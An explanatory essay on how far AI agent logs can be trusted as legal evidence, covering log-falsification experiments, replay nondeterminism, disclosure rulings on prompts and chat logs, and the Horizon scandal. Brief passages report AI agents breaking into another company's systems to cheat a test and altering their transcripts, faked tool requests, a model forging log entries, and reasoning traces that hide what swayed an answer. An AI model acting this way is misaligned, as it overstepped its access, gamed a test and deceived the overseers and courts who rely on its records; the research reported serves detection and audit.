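A hash chain can't show that a log entry was true when it was written, or that the log is complete. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Hearsay* using a harness, the software that runs an agent, passes messages between the model and its tools, and normally writes the log. They gave one harness a hash chain and made it falsify its own log as it ran. It left out the model's reply in 14 runs and added a sentence the model never wrote in another 14. The chain passed verification in all 28 runs.

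Gaps also occur unintentionally. SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness, accepts one tool request at a time. If the model sends three together, the harness rejects them and prompts it to send one, but logs neither the original requests nor the rejection. In 19 of 28 runs, its logs were missing requests the model had made. With a harness like that, a legal agent might request three files, get only one and never return to the others, and an opponent reading the log would think it had requested only one.

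Careful reading doesn't reliably reveal that a log has been altered. Dai and colleagues altered 115 logs in one place each and showed them to readers who didn't have the originals. A majority of the human readers spotted 37 per cent of the altered logs and wrongly suspected 10 per cent of the clean ones. The AI readers spotted more, but the one that caught 85 per cent also flagged 42 per cent of the clean logs.

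A second record, kept by something other than the harness, worked much better. It covered all traffic between the harness and the model, every process that ran and every file that changed, and the researchers compared it with the harness's own log. In a test with rules fixed beforehand, the comparison exposed 64 of 66 alterations and reported no false additions in 84 clean logs. It also found real omissions in 15 of the clean logs, all from SWE-agent.

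The researchers then gave an AI model the comparison rules and asked it to add false entries that would pass. None of the text it wrote itself passed. It succeeded only by copying a genuine sentence from elsewhere in the log, and a small change to the rules then stopped that too. The logs came from coding tasks of at most seven minutes, and an agent that works on a case for days would be a harder test.

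None of the sixteen agent frameworks that Dai and colleagues examined kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the program that wrote it, so a law firm that wants such a record will probably have to add it. A second record would be most convincing if it came from someone the firm doesn't control, such as the model's supplier. In the study, the supplier's stored copies of all 708 model calls matched the researchers' own. But law firms often ask suppliers to keep nothing, for confidentiality, which removes the independent copy.

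The agent should have no way to write to either record, because it might tamper with them. Smyth and colleagues describe a 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, while trying to cheat on a test. The agents expected someone to inspect their transcripts and experimented with altering them. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, found clear signs of faked tool requests in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts.

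*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) distinguishes disproving a claim about an agent from confirming it. Suppose the worker's lawyers say that a person checked every chronology entry against the original evidence. A single unchecked entry disproves this, provided that the record of checks is complete. Confirming it requires records that would have revealed any unchecked entry. If some of those records are missing, nobody can decide whether the claim is true.

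Zhao and colleagues also recommend stating the claim precisely before anyone looks at the records. "A person checked every entry" could become "for each of the 46 entries in the filed version, a named lawyer opened the cited page or played the cited minute before 10:52". The second version can be checked against the log, although the log still can't show whether the lawyer was paying attention.

### Running the agent again

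An opponent might prefer to replay the work by giving the agent the same folder and seeing whether it makes the same mistake. Replay works well for ordinary software, but language models are less predictable. A setting called temperature controls how randomly they choose words, and at zero they should always pick the most probable next word.

Outputs can vary even at temperature zero. *GYROval* (2026) cites an experiment by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, which ran the same request 1,000 times at that setting and got 80 different answers. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) found distinct outputs in about 24 per cent of repeated runs with GPT-4o-mini and 9 per cent with the smaller Llama 3.1 8B. At a fairly ordinary temperature of 0.7, almost every run gave a new answer.

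This happens mostly because computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can slightly change the total. In a common number format, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes to 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) comes to 0.6. A busy service processes many customers' requests together, and the size of the group can change the order of addition. If two words are almost equally probable, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and all the text after it may change too.

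Most words are not that close. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) compared several kinds of chip and found that variation between them was negligible for words to which the model gave a probability near zero or 100 per cent, but significant for words between 20 and 80 per cent. It tested text models, but if speech recognition behaves the same way, replay would be least dependable for mumbled words, the words lawyers are most likely to dispute.

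An operator who controls the computers can make a model repeat its output exactly. When Thinking Machines Lab used software that keeps the calculation the same however many requests are processed together, all 1,000 answers were identical. *GYROval* reports that such settings reduce the amount of work a system can handle by about a third, and that hosted services do not guarantee identical results.

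Hosted models also change. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) warns that providers alter their systems without notice and advises researchers to archive the raw outputs. Providers also eventually withdraw models. Text-davinci-003 was one of OpenAI's leading models in late 2022, and OpenAI shut it down in January 2024. Many lawsuits last longer than that. A firm that expects a dispute could use a model whose files it can store, and keep a copy of those files with their hash.

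Replaying a long task from the beginning is the least promising approach, because small differences add up over many steps. Replaying a single step from the input saved in the log is better. The company's expert could run the recording through the same transcription tool 50 times and count how often "don't" disappears. If it never does, that doesn't prove the log wrong. If it disappears in 20 runs, the rest of the transcript is suspect too.

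British police guidance from 2012 says that an independent person should be able to examine the recorded processes and reach the same result. ISO/IEC 27037, the international standard for collecting and preserving digital evidence, similarly calls for work that others can audit and repeat. An examiner who copies a phone can meet both standards, because a correct copy has the same hash every time, but an agent that writes a chronology usually can't. Its operator can still save every input and output so that others can examine what the agent did, even if they can't reproduce it.

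### The model's own explanation

The reasoning that many models write out before they answer may resemble a log, but it is generated text and may leave out what actually influenced the result. An opponent who finds "The manager told Dana before Thursday, so I will enter this under Wednesday" therefore can't be sure that this explains the entry.

Researchers test this by asking a multiple-choice question, then asking it again with a hint that points to a particular answer, such as a remark that the user favours it. If the answer changes to match the hint, they check whether the reasoning acknowledges the hint. Research from 2025 found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning acknowledged it only 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39 per cent. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the test on twelve models whose files are publicly available and found rates from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent.

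For hints about what the user wanted to hear, the average was about 54 per cent. Lawyers often give such hints. If the paralegal had typed "Dana obviously knew by Wednesday, so please show that in the chronology", the agent might have taken the date from her message while its reasoning mentioned only the manager's words. The log therefore needs to include her exact instructions.

The final answer may reveal even less than the reasoning. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) found that the two diverged in 55.4 per cent of 10,506 cases where a hint had changed the answer. The rates in such studies depend partly on how researchers define an acknowledgment. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same cases gave rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. Quiz questions with planted hints are also quite different from legal work.

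Bindschaedler and colleagues leave the reasoning out of their log because it varies between models and raises privacy concerns, and because some providers may forbid customers to store it. That seems too strict for a lawsuit. The reasoning is worth keeping because it can show an opponent where to look for an error, for example if it includes a guess about the date. But the log should contain enough to trace the error without the reasoning.

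### Checking a sample

An opponent can also test the finished work without knowing how the agent produced it. In a larger case, the chronology might contain 10,000 statements, each with a citation. At three minutes each, checking them all would take 500 hours, while checking a random sample of 300 would take 15 hours.

Suppose all 300 turn out to be correct. That is encouraging, but it doesn't mean that the other 9,700 are. The sample covers 3 per cent of the statements, so any particular error has a 97 per cent chance of escaping it. If there were 100 errors, the chance of missing all of them would be:

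0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 4.8 per cent

By the usual 95 per cent standard, the opponent can therefore rule out much more than 100 errors (about 1 per cent), but not 100 or fewer. A quick way to get this limit is to divide 3 by the number of statements checked. One error in the sample would raise the limit to about 1.6 per cent. To show that the whole chronology contained no more than about 10 errors, someone would have to check roughly 2,600 statements and find nothing wrong.

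One error in a hundred may be acceptable for delivery dates but not for what Dana knew, so the company's lawyers should check every statement about her and sample the rest. They should choose the sample themselves, or agree on a random method, after the worker's lawyers have finalized the text. The hash of the filed version shows that nobody corrected it afterwards.

The opponent can't use this kind of sample to find events that the agent left out. To find those, the opponent has to choose random pages or minutes of the evidence and check whether the chronology includes what matters in them. Doctors who checked medical notes against transcripts found more omissions than unsupported statements, so this second sample may reveal more problems than the first.

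Both checks depend on citations to the original evidence. If an entry cites only an AI summary, the log is the only way to trace that summary back to the recording.

### Draft standards and the EU AI Act

Under the redrafted note to Rule 707, American judges would ask what records an AI system keeps, but the note doesn't require any. California's SB 524 requires police to keep the first AI draft of a report, which corresponds to one entry in the crane log. Several standards for fuller logs are in progress. According to Zhao and colleagues, an international standard on AI logging, ISO/IEC 24970, had reached its final draft by September 2026, and a European one, prEN 18229-1, was awaiting approval.

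Zhao and colleagues also examined a September draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops technical standards for the internet. The draft would require audit records that reveal tampering and contain at least seven fields. These fields include the action the agent requested but not the details that determine its effect, such as the recipient of an email. An AI agent doing legal work could meet that minimum with an entry showing that it opened a file but not which one.

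Unlike a voluntary standard, the EU's AI Act legally requires high-risk AI systems to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, according to the European Commission's *Article 12*. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* says providers must keep the logs under their control for at least six months. Organisations that use the systems must do the same, according to the appliedAI Institute.

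These duties do not apply yet. Mondaq reports that an amendment published in July 2026 moved the start date for listed uses, including law enforcement, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI built into regulated products, the start date is 2 August 2028.

The Act will help some litigants more than others. Its list of high-risk uses includes systems that help police assess the reliability of evidence and systems that help judges research facts and law. The list probably doesn't cover the crane lawyers' agent, because the lawyers are neither police nor judges. A transcription tool might not count as high-risk either, even when police use it, because the Act exempts some systems that perform only a narrow procedural task.

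Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to log events that help to identify risks and monitor how the system works, which may not be the events an opposing party needs. It specifies what a log must contain only for remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition in public places. Those logs must include the times of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. A similar list for systems that process evidence would be more useful to a defendant than the general requirement.

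Six months is also short for legal purposes. An injured worker may have two or three years to sue, and a criminal appeal can come even later. A company could keep the log for the Act's minimum period and delete it before anyone knew it mattered.

### Cost and confidentiality

Storage is a weak excuse for lawyers not to keep a log, because logs are small and cheap to store. In Bindschaedler and colleagues' tests, each entry took up 512 bytes and added about 48 millionths of a second. 100,000 entries would need about 51 megabytes, not much more than a good-quality recording of the 40-minute interview. Recording their hashes on one of the cheaper blockchains would cost about $2.30.

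Storing the texts and files that the entries refer to takes additional space, and so does keeping a second record. Dai and colleagues' independent record had to be about as large as the logs it checked, and was nearly three times as large in the form they stored it. Nian and colleagues measured a delay of 8.3 milliseconds for a system that also checks each action before it happens, too short a delay for a person waiting for a chronology to notice.

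Confidentiality is a more serious objection. A full log of the crane case would put the manager's interview, the worker's medical records and the lawyers' instructions in one place, so anyone who stole it would get most of the file. Logging less would reduce that danger, but if the lawyers left out the transcript, nobody could trace the false sentence to the missing "don't".

A better solution is to keep only hashes, times and event types in the chain and store the encrypted contents elsewhere. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a system that can erase old contents this way without breaking the chain, so an organisation can delete personal data and still prove that an event took place. After the contents are erased, a court could confirm that the tool produced a transcript at 09:05:02, but not whether "don't" was in it. Lawyers should therefore keep the contents until the case and any appeal are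 over.

A hash can also reveal an item that is easy to guess. If the item is only a name, for example, an opponent could hash every employee's name and see which one matches. Adding a long random value to each item before hashing it prevents this, as long as the value stays secret until the lawyers choose to disclose the item.

If the log's contents were encrypted, the worker's lawyers could disclose only part of it. Bindschaedler and colleagues give every entry its own key, so an auditor who needs three entries out of a thousand can open only those three. The company's lawyers might receive the transcript, the summary and the chronology while the paralegal's instructions stayed encrypted. They would still see that the instructions existed and when she gave them, and the hash would stop anyone from substituting a more innocent version later.

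However, the arrangement depends on cooperation. The keys for a batch of entries all derive from one master key, so if a court ordered the lawyers to hand it over, every entry in the batch would become readable. Lawyers who use such a system should log their instructions and the processing of evidence in separate batches from the start.

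## Can the opposing party obtain the logs, prompts and software?

The crane company's lawyers ask for the complete log of the agent's run, from the paralegal's instructions to the finished chronology. The worker's lawyers will probably refuse. They may say that the log is confidential legal work, that the AI provider has deleted its copy, or that the transcription software is someone else's trade secret. Their chance of success depends a lot on whether they want to use the agent's output as evidence.

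American law can protect logs, prompts and software from disclosure in two ways. Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications between a client and a lawyer made to seek or give legal advice. Work-product protection covers material prepared for litigation. As Inside Class Actions' *A Closer Look* (2026) explains, an opponent can obtain fact work product by showing that it has a substantial need for the material and cannot get the equivalent elsewhere without undue hardship. Opinion work product, which reveals a lawyer's thinking, has almost complete protection.

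### Prompts that lawyers write

In *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, authors alleged that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on their books without permission. Their lawyers tested ChatGPT before suing and used some of the results in the complaint. OpenAI asked for the account settings and for all the other prompts and outputs, including those that did not support the authors' claims.

In June 2024, a magistrate judge ordered the authors to hand over everything. Duane Morris' *California Federal Court Rejects AI Class Action Plaintiffs' Cherry Picking* (2024) reports that he regarded the test results as closer to bare facts than to legal opinions. District Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín reversed him in August, finding that the prompts contained the lawyers' "mental impressions and opinions about how to interrogate ChatGPT" (quoted in eDiscovery Today's *Motion for Relief in Prompts and Outputs Production Order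 Granted*, 2024). McGuireWoods (2024) explains that the authors had given up protection only for the prompts behind the results in their complaint. Another judge in the same district followed Martínez-Olguín's reasoning in *Concord v. Anthropic* in 2025.

The ruling makes sense for the prompts, because a series of questions can show what a lawyer hopes to prove. It is harder to defend for the settings and the failed tests. If a lawyer runs 100 tests and reports only the three that worked, an opponent most needs to see the failures. OpenAI could at least run experiments on its own system, but most opponents don't have a system of their own to test.

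In the crane case, the paralegal's instructions would probably count as opinion work product if she wrote them under a lawyer's direction. The company would have a better argument for obtaining the file hashes, error messages and raw transcript, which reveal little about anyone's strategy. But *Tremblay* protected even account settings, and the choice of files could show what the lawyers considered important.

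The recording of the interview may also be work product until the lawyers use it. The manager can get it more easily than the company can, because Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 26(b)(3)(C) lets a witness obtain his own previous statement on request.

### Litigants who consult a chatbot

On 10 February 2026, two federal judges reached opposite results on whether litigants could keep their own chatbot conversations from the other side.

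In *United States v. Heppner*, Judge Jed Rakoff let prosecutors read about 31 documents that the defendant had created with Anthropic's Claude (Rakoff, 2026). Bradley Heppner, an executive accused of defrauding investors of more than $150 million, had used Claude to write reports on his possible defence. His lawyers had not suggested this, but he later shared the reports with them. FBI agents found the documents when they searched his home.

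Rakoff found that attorney-client privilege did not apply, because Claude is not a lawyer and the conversations were not confidential. Anthropic's privacy policy allowed it to train on users' inputs and disclose them to third parties, including regulators. Work-product protection failed because the lawyers had not asked for the reports and the reports did not reflect their strategy at the time. Rakoff added that if the lawyers had told Heppner to use Claude, Claude might arguably have counted as a lawyer's agent.

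In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, Sohyon Warner was suing without a lawyer, and the defendants wanted all information about her use of AI in the case. Magistrate Judge Anthony Patti of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan refused. He wrote in his order that a litigant loses work-product protection only by disclosing material to an adversary or in a way likely to put it in an adversary's hands. He found that using ChatGPT or a similar program was not such a disclosure because these programs "are tools, not persons". He also refused because the defendants had asked after discovery closed and because the information was irrelevant or not worth the burden.

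Mintz's *Three Courts, No Consensus* (2026) describes the early rulings as conflicting, while Jones Walker attributes the different results mainly to different facts. Much of the conflict is only apparent. Rakoff discussed confidentiality under attorney-client privilege, which a client usually loses by telling any outsider, whereas Patti discussed work product, which stays protected after disclosure to a friendly outsider. Warner was also representing herself, so her chats contained the litigation thinking that a lawyer would otherwise have done.

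There is still a real disagreement about whether a party who has a lawyer can create work product alone. Rakoff rejected an earlier New York decision that said yes. The federal civil rule covers material prepared "by or for" a party, which supports the broader view, though Heppner's case was criminal. In *Tate Group v. Legacy*, a court applying Texas's broad work-product rule disagreed with *Heppner* and protected most of a party representative's ChatGPT conversations, according to Baker Donelson's *Are Your AI Chats Discoverable?*

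Other courts have protected self-represented litigants. In *Morgan v. V2X* (March 2026), a Colorado federal court held that storing work with an AI provider does not automatically waive a litigant's protection for it (Crowell & Moring's *Tracker of Court Rulings on Legal Privilege and Artificial Intelligence Tools*). In *Assini v. Hayward*, the court quashed a subpoena to OpenAI for a self-represented defendant's ChatGPT materials. Baker Donelson counted at least eight rulings in about four months. No appeals court has yet reviewed any of them, so other courts remain free to disagree.

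Even these courts require some disclosure. *Morgan* required the litigant to name any AI tool that had received confidential information, and *Tate* required a list of the discovery documents shared with ChatGPT. Law360's *Midjourney Faces Discovery Limits Into Studios' AI Use* reports a similar ruling in the copyright case that Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. brought against the image generator Midjourney. The judge ordered the studios to produce some data on their own AI use but found Midjourney's broader requests irrelevant or barred by work-product protection. These rulings suggest that the crane company could at least learn which agent its opponents used, but probably not what they typed.

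### Giving up protection by using the output

A party usually cannot rely on protected work in court while withholding the parts that would help the other side test it. In *United States v. Nobles* (1975), a defence lawyer wanted an investigator to testify about interviews he had conducted with prosecution witnesses, but wanted to keep the investigator's report private. The Supreme Court held that the testimony would waive work-product protection for the matters it covered.

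The same problem has come up with an expert's prompts. The Conservation Law Foundation (CLF), an environmental group, is suing over a Shell fuel terminal in New Haven, Connecticut. Its expert, the historian Naomi Oreskes, had a research assistant use GPT-4o to pick out documents for her to read. She described the AI as "a sieve". In May 2026, a magistrate judge ordered CLF to disclose the prompts because they were part of her methodology. Arnold & Porter's *Court Rules Experts' AI Prompts Are Fair Game Under Rule 26* (2026) calls the ruling among the first of its kind.

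In November 2026, District Judge Vernon Oliver upheld the order. He added that prompts used to select an expert's documents are part of the basis for her opinions, which federal rules require her report to disclose. Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2026) reports that CLF has until 18 December to comply, but it may have little to hand over. CLF told Shell in August 2025 that nobody had stored the experimental prompts. E&E News' *Climate lawsuit hints at how courts may treat AI* reports that CLF asked Oliver to suspend the May order, arguing that it required disclosure of material that does not exist.

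This reasoning is fair to the opposing party, because if the prompt asked only for documents that made Shell look careless, Oreskes might never have seen those that pointed the other way. The opposing party could not detect this from her report, even if she had described what she read honestly.

The crane lawyers face different risks depending on what they do with the agent's work:

- If they use the chronology only to plan their case, the log probably stays protected.
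- If they file the chronology, they can no longer keep the chronology itself private. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 502(a), an intentional waiver extends to undisclosed material on the same subject if fairness requires a court to consider them together. The company could argue that nobody can judge the "Wednesday" entry fairly without the transcript and summary behind it.
- If their engineer relies on the brake-wear program, the company has a strong claim to her prompts, settings and data.

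The second situation is the least certain. *Tremblay* suggests that filing one AI result does not oblige a party to disclose every unused one, while *Nobles* suggests that a party must disclose enough for the other side to test the material that party relies on. A judge could reconcile the two by ordering the lawyers to produce the intermediate texts behind the disputed entry but not their abandoned drafts on other subjects.

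### Logs that disappear

Someone who reasonably expects a lawsuit must preserve relevant material. If a party loses electronic information because it didn't take reasonable steps to preserve it, and the information cannot be replaced, Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 37(e) lets the judge order measures to cure the harm. The judge can impose the most severe penalties, such as telling jurors to assume that the information was unfavourable to that party or ending the case, only if the party intended to deprive the other side of the information.

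Many AI services delete conversations automatically or when a user asks. This is normally lawful before anyone expects a dispute, but a party that leaves automatic deletion running once a dispute is expected may breach its duty to preserve evidence. The duty generally covers only records that exist, so it does not usually apply to a log that a firm's AI agent never kept.

The largest dispute about deletion arose in the copyright cases against OpenAI. In January 2025, newspapers suing the company complained that it was deleting ChatGPT's output logs. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang first refused to order OpenAI to keep everything, and asked whether it could separate or anonymise the chats that users wanted to delete. On 13 May, she ordered the company to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete (Wang (2025), in *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig*).

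The newspapers worried that the deleted chats might contain more evidence of infringement than the ones users kept. In June, District Judge Sidney Stein agreed that the court could infer that some users might delete chats because they were using ChatGPT to infringe copyright, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025). If so, a sample of the surviving chats would underestimate the amount of infringement.

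OpenAI objected that the order violated its users' privacy, a strong objection in the case of users who had deliberately deleted conversations. The parties later agreed to end the continuing duty to preserve logs as of 26 September 2025. OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already saved, except those from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, and to continue preserving the output of certain accounts, as MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025) reports.

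The parties next disputed which logs the newspapers could see. OpenAI proposed a sample of 20 million anonymised logs but then wanted to hand over only the conversations that involved the plaintiffs' works. Wang ordered it to produce the whole sample, and Stein upheld her decision on 5 January 2026 (National Law Review, 2026). Logs without the newspapers' content could still be relevant to OpenAI's fair use defence.

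OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law* (2025) argued that disclosure on this scale was out of proportion to the needs of the case. According to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026), Wang relied on three safeguards: cutting the number of logs from tens of billions to 20 million, removing identifying details, and restricting use of the data by court order. Removing names helps, but what people type can also identify them, so the restriction on use is probably the most important protection.

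Chat logs can even become public. In December 2026, a federal judge in California ordered the release of the ChatGPT conversations of the person responsible for a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Victims, their families and the provincial government are suing OpenAI, which had fought to keep the logs secret (Owen, 2026, *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations*).

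The crane company could make a much narrower request than the newspapers did. If it named the project, the recording and the week the agent worked, the worker's lawyers could preserve those logs without involving any stranger's data. The company should ask early, because the provider may delete its copy within weeks.

Confidentiality orders can require deletion rather than preservation. In *Airbnb v. Tillman*, a trademark case in Kansas, an order required a party to certify, before submitting confidential files to an AI tool, that it could delete them from the tool, among other safeguards. Alan Tillman, who represented himself, gave an AI agent access to a folder on his own drive that contained Airbnb's files. He argued that he had uploaded nothing, but in December 2026 the judge held that giving the agent access counted as submitting the files. Tillman also conceded that he "cannot independently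 certify the operation of provider-controlled retention or backup systems" (Robinson (2026), in *Kansas court says an AI agent's folder access was submission*).

Most users, like Tillman, can't inspect a provider's backups, so they can't promise that a log is gone or that it will still exist when an opponent asks for it.

### Source code and trade secrets

A log records what a program did, but an opponent may also want to know how the program works. Vendors often argue that their source code, the instructions programmers wrote, is a trade secret. New Jersey courts faced this argument before generative AI became common.

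In *State v. Chun* (2008), experts examined the source code of a breath-test machine and found faults, including one that affected results when a driver gave a third breath sample. Ordinary tests could easily have missed that fault because it appeared only under those conditions. New Jersey's supreme court accepted the machine as generally reliable but ordered corrections.

*State v. Pickett* (2021) concerned TrueAllele, a program that analyses samples containing DNA from several people. It calculates how much more likely a sample would be if a suspect had contributed to it than if a stranger had. Prosecutors in a murder case wanted to use its results against Corey Pickett, and his lawyers asked to examine the code.

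The developer, Cybergenetics, replied that competitors could copy the code and that validation studies had already shown the program worked. It said reading all 170,000 lines at ten lines an hour would take eight and a half years. It offered to let the defence inspect the code under strict conditions, including liability of $1 million if the defence mishandled the company's secrets.

The appeals court ordered access to the source code and related documents under a protective order, so that the defence could challenge TrueAllele's reliability before trial. A court can address the company's reasonable concern about competitors by limiting who sees the code and what they may do with it. The eight-and-a-half-year estimate was less convincing, because an expert can search for the important parts and test them.

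In 2016, a federal judge in New York ordered access to the code of another DNA program, the city laboratory's Forensic Statistical Tool. A defence expert then discovered a function that sometimes discarded data without alerting the user. The laboratory maintained that this did not undermine its results, but the defence could not have raised the issue without the code.

*State v. Arteaga* (2023) extended this approach to facial recognition. New York police had compared an image from a robbery in New Jersey with their database and suggested Francisco Arteaga as a possible match. Witnesses then picked him out from photographs. His lawyers wanted the program's identity, source code and error rates, as well as the original and edited images, the list of other candidates and information about the analyst.

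Prosecutors, rather than a software company, opposed the request. The appeals court agreed that the defence needed this discovery, because the technology was new and its reliability affected the identification. That was so even though the match was only a lead, because if the software suggested the wrong man and he looked like the robber, an honest witness could easily choose him too.

Source code may be less useful for newer AI than the other items on Arteaga's list. A language model's behaviour depends mainly on billions of numerical values set in training, which nobody can read as a set of rules. An expert would learn more by measuring the same version's error rate on test recordings. For the crane transcript, the company should therefore ask for testing access and the exact settings before it disputes access to the source code.

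The law professor Rebecca Wexler argues in *Life, Liberty, and Trade Secrets* (2018) that courts should not recognise a special trade-secret privilege in criminal cases. Companies already reveal valuable code under confidentiality orders in patent lawsuits, where money is at stake, so it would be strange to reject that arrangement when a defendant may go to prison.

### Confronting a machine

Criminal defendants have disclosure rights that the crane company lacks. Under *Brady v. Maryland* (1963), prosecutors must disclose evidence that is favourable to the defence and material to guilt or punishment. Later rulings extend this duty to evidence that undermines a prosecution witness and to information known only to the police. Federal Rule of Criminal Procedure 16 also lets defendants obtain certain documents the government holds and details of its expert testimony.

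A vendor's internal error reports may fall outside these duties if the government never had them. Defendants can also struggle to show that missing records would have helped. In *Lynch v. State* (2018), Florida police had used facial recognition to identify Willie Lynch from a photograph taken during a drug sale. Lynch wanted the other pictures that the program had suggested. An appeals court upheld his conviction, partly because he could not show that the people in those pictures looked like the seller, which was hard to show without seeing them.

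The Sixth Amendment gives criminal defendants the right to confront the witnesses against them. In *Crawford v. Washington* (2004), the Supreme Court held that prosecutors generally can't use an absent witness's "testimonial" statement, such as a formal statement to police, unless the witness is unavailable and the defendant had an earlier chance to cross-examine the witness. *Melendez-Diaz v. Massachusetts* (2009) applied this rule to laboratory certificates. *Smith v. Arizona* (2024) made it harder for prosecutors to avoid the rule by having another expert repeat an absent analyst's findings.

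These decisions assume that a person made the statement. Several federal appeals courts have held that data generated by a machine is not a witness's statement, so the right to confront witnesses does not apply to it. If a laboratory replaces an analyst with software that reaches the same conclusion, the defendant may therefore lose the right to question anyone about how the software reached it.

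Treating the software as a witness would not help much either. A program can't swear an oath, and asking a chatbot why it gave an answer only produces more generated text. Andrea Roth, who advised the federal rules committee, proposes other safeguards in *Machine Testimony* (2017), including disclosure and access before trial so that the defence can test the machine, and the use of its earlier inconsistent outputs to challenge it. Ed Cheng and Alex Nunn similarly argue in *Beyond the Witness* (2019) that when evidence comes from a process, a party should have the means to examine that process rather than a ritual confrontation with someone who operated it.

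The main reply is that the defence can cross-examine a human expert. In *People v. Wakefield* (2022), New York's highest court rejected a confrontation claim about TrueAllele because its developer had testified at the trial, where the defence could question him about his assumptions, tests and design choices.

That reply works well if the expert knows the system and the opponent has been able to test it, but badly for an officer who only typed a question into a commercial chatbot. Even the developer of a large neural network may only be able to say that it is accurate overall. Cross-examination is then much more useful if the defence has already run the system and found cases where it fails.

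### Horizon and the English presumption

Cases in England show that defendants can be badly harmed when they can't get a system's records. Until 2000, prosecutors in England and Wales who relied on a computer record had to show that the computer had been working properly. The Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, recommended repealing this rule because it was hard to satisfy for complex systems. Courts now presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it wasn't.

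Shortly before the change, the Post Office had begun introducing Horizon, an accounting system built and run by Fujitsu. Horizon sometimes showed false shortfalls in branch accounts. The Post Office blamed the self-employed subpostmasters who ran the branches and prosecuted many of them for theft or false accounting. More than 900 were convicted between 1999 and 2015 in cases that relied on Horizon. The Post Office itself brought about 700 of those cases.

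Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, was accused of stealing about £74,000. Her lawyers repeatedly sought more Horizon data and records of its faults. They asked judges to halt the case because disclosure was inadequate, but the judges refused. Weeks before her trial in 2010, a Fujitsu engineer wrote a note describing a bug in a newer version of Horizon that made branch accounts show wrong balances, but her lawyers did not receive it. A jury convicted her, and she went to prison while pregnant.

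She needed Fujitsu's records for evidence that Horizon was faulty, and without it the presumption made her complaints easy to dismiss. The presumption was only part of the cause. English prosecutors already had a duty to disclose material that might undermine their case, and the Post Office failed to comply.

In December 2019, after hundreds of subpostmasters sued, a High Court judge found that Horizon contained bugs that could cause false shortfalls and that Fujitsu staff could alter branch accounts remotely. In April 2021, the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions, including Misra's, and said the Post Office had effectively tried to reverse the burden of proof. In May 2024, Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions by statute.

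In 2020, a group of lawyers and computer scientists proposed replacing the presumption. A party relying on computer evidence would first disclose the system's known faults, changes and security audits. If those records gave reason for doubt, the party would have to prove that the evidence was reliable. This would be little work for a party with a well-kept system, and would give a defendant like Misra records to show an expert.

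AI makes the presumption that a computer was working properly harder to apply, because a program can give a wrong answer while working as designed. For example, a transcription model can fill a silence with a plausible sentence without malfunctioning. A court could correctly presume that the model was working and still know very little about whether the witness said those words.

The Ministry of Justice opened a call for evidence on the presumption in January 2025. It asked how to distinguish evidence that software generates, as Horizon did, from material that a device only records, such as a text message or photograph. A strict rule for every digital file would burden routine prosecutions, but an AI transcript does not fit clearly into either category. The call closed in April 2025, and later that year ministers told Parliament they were considering the responses.
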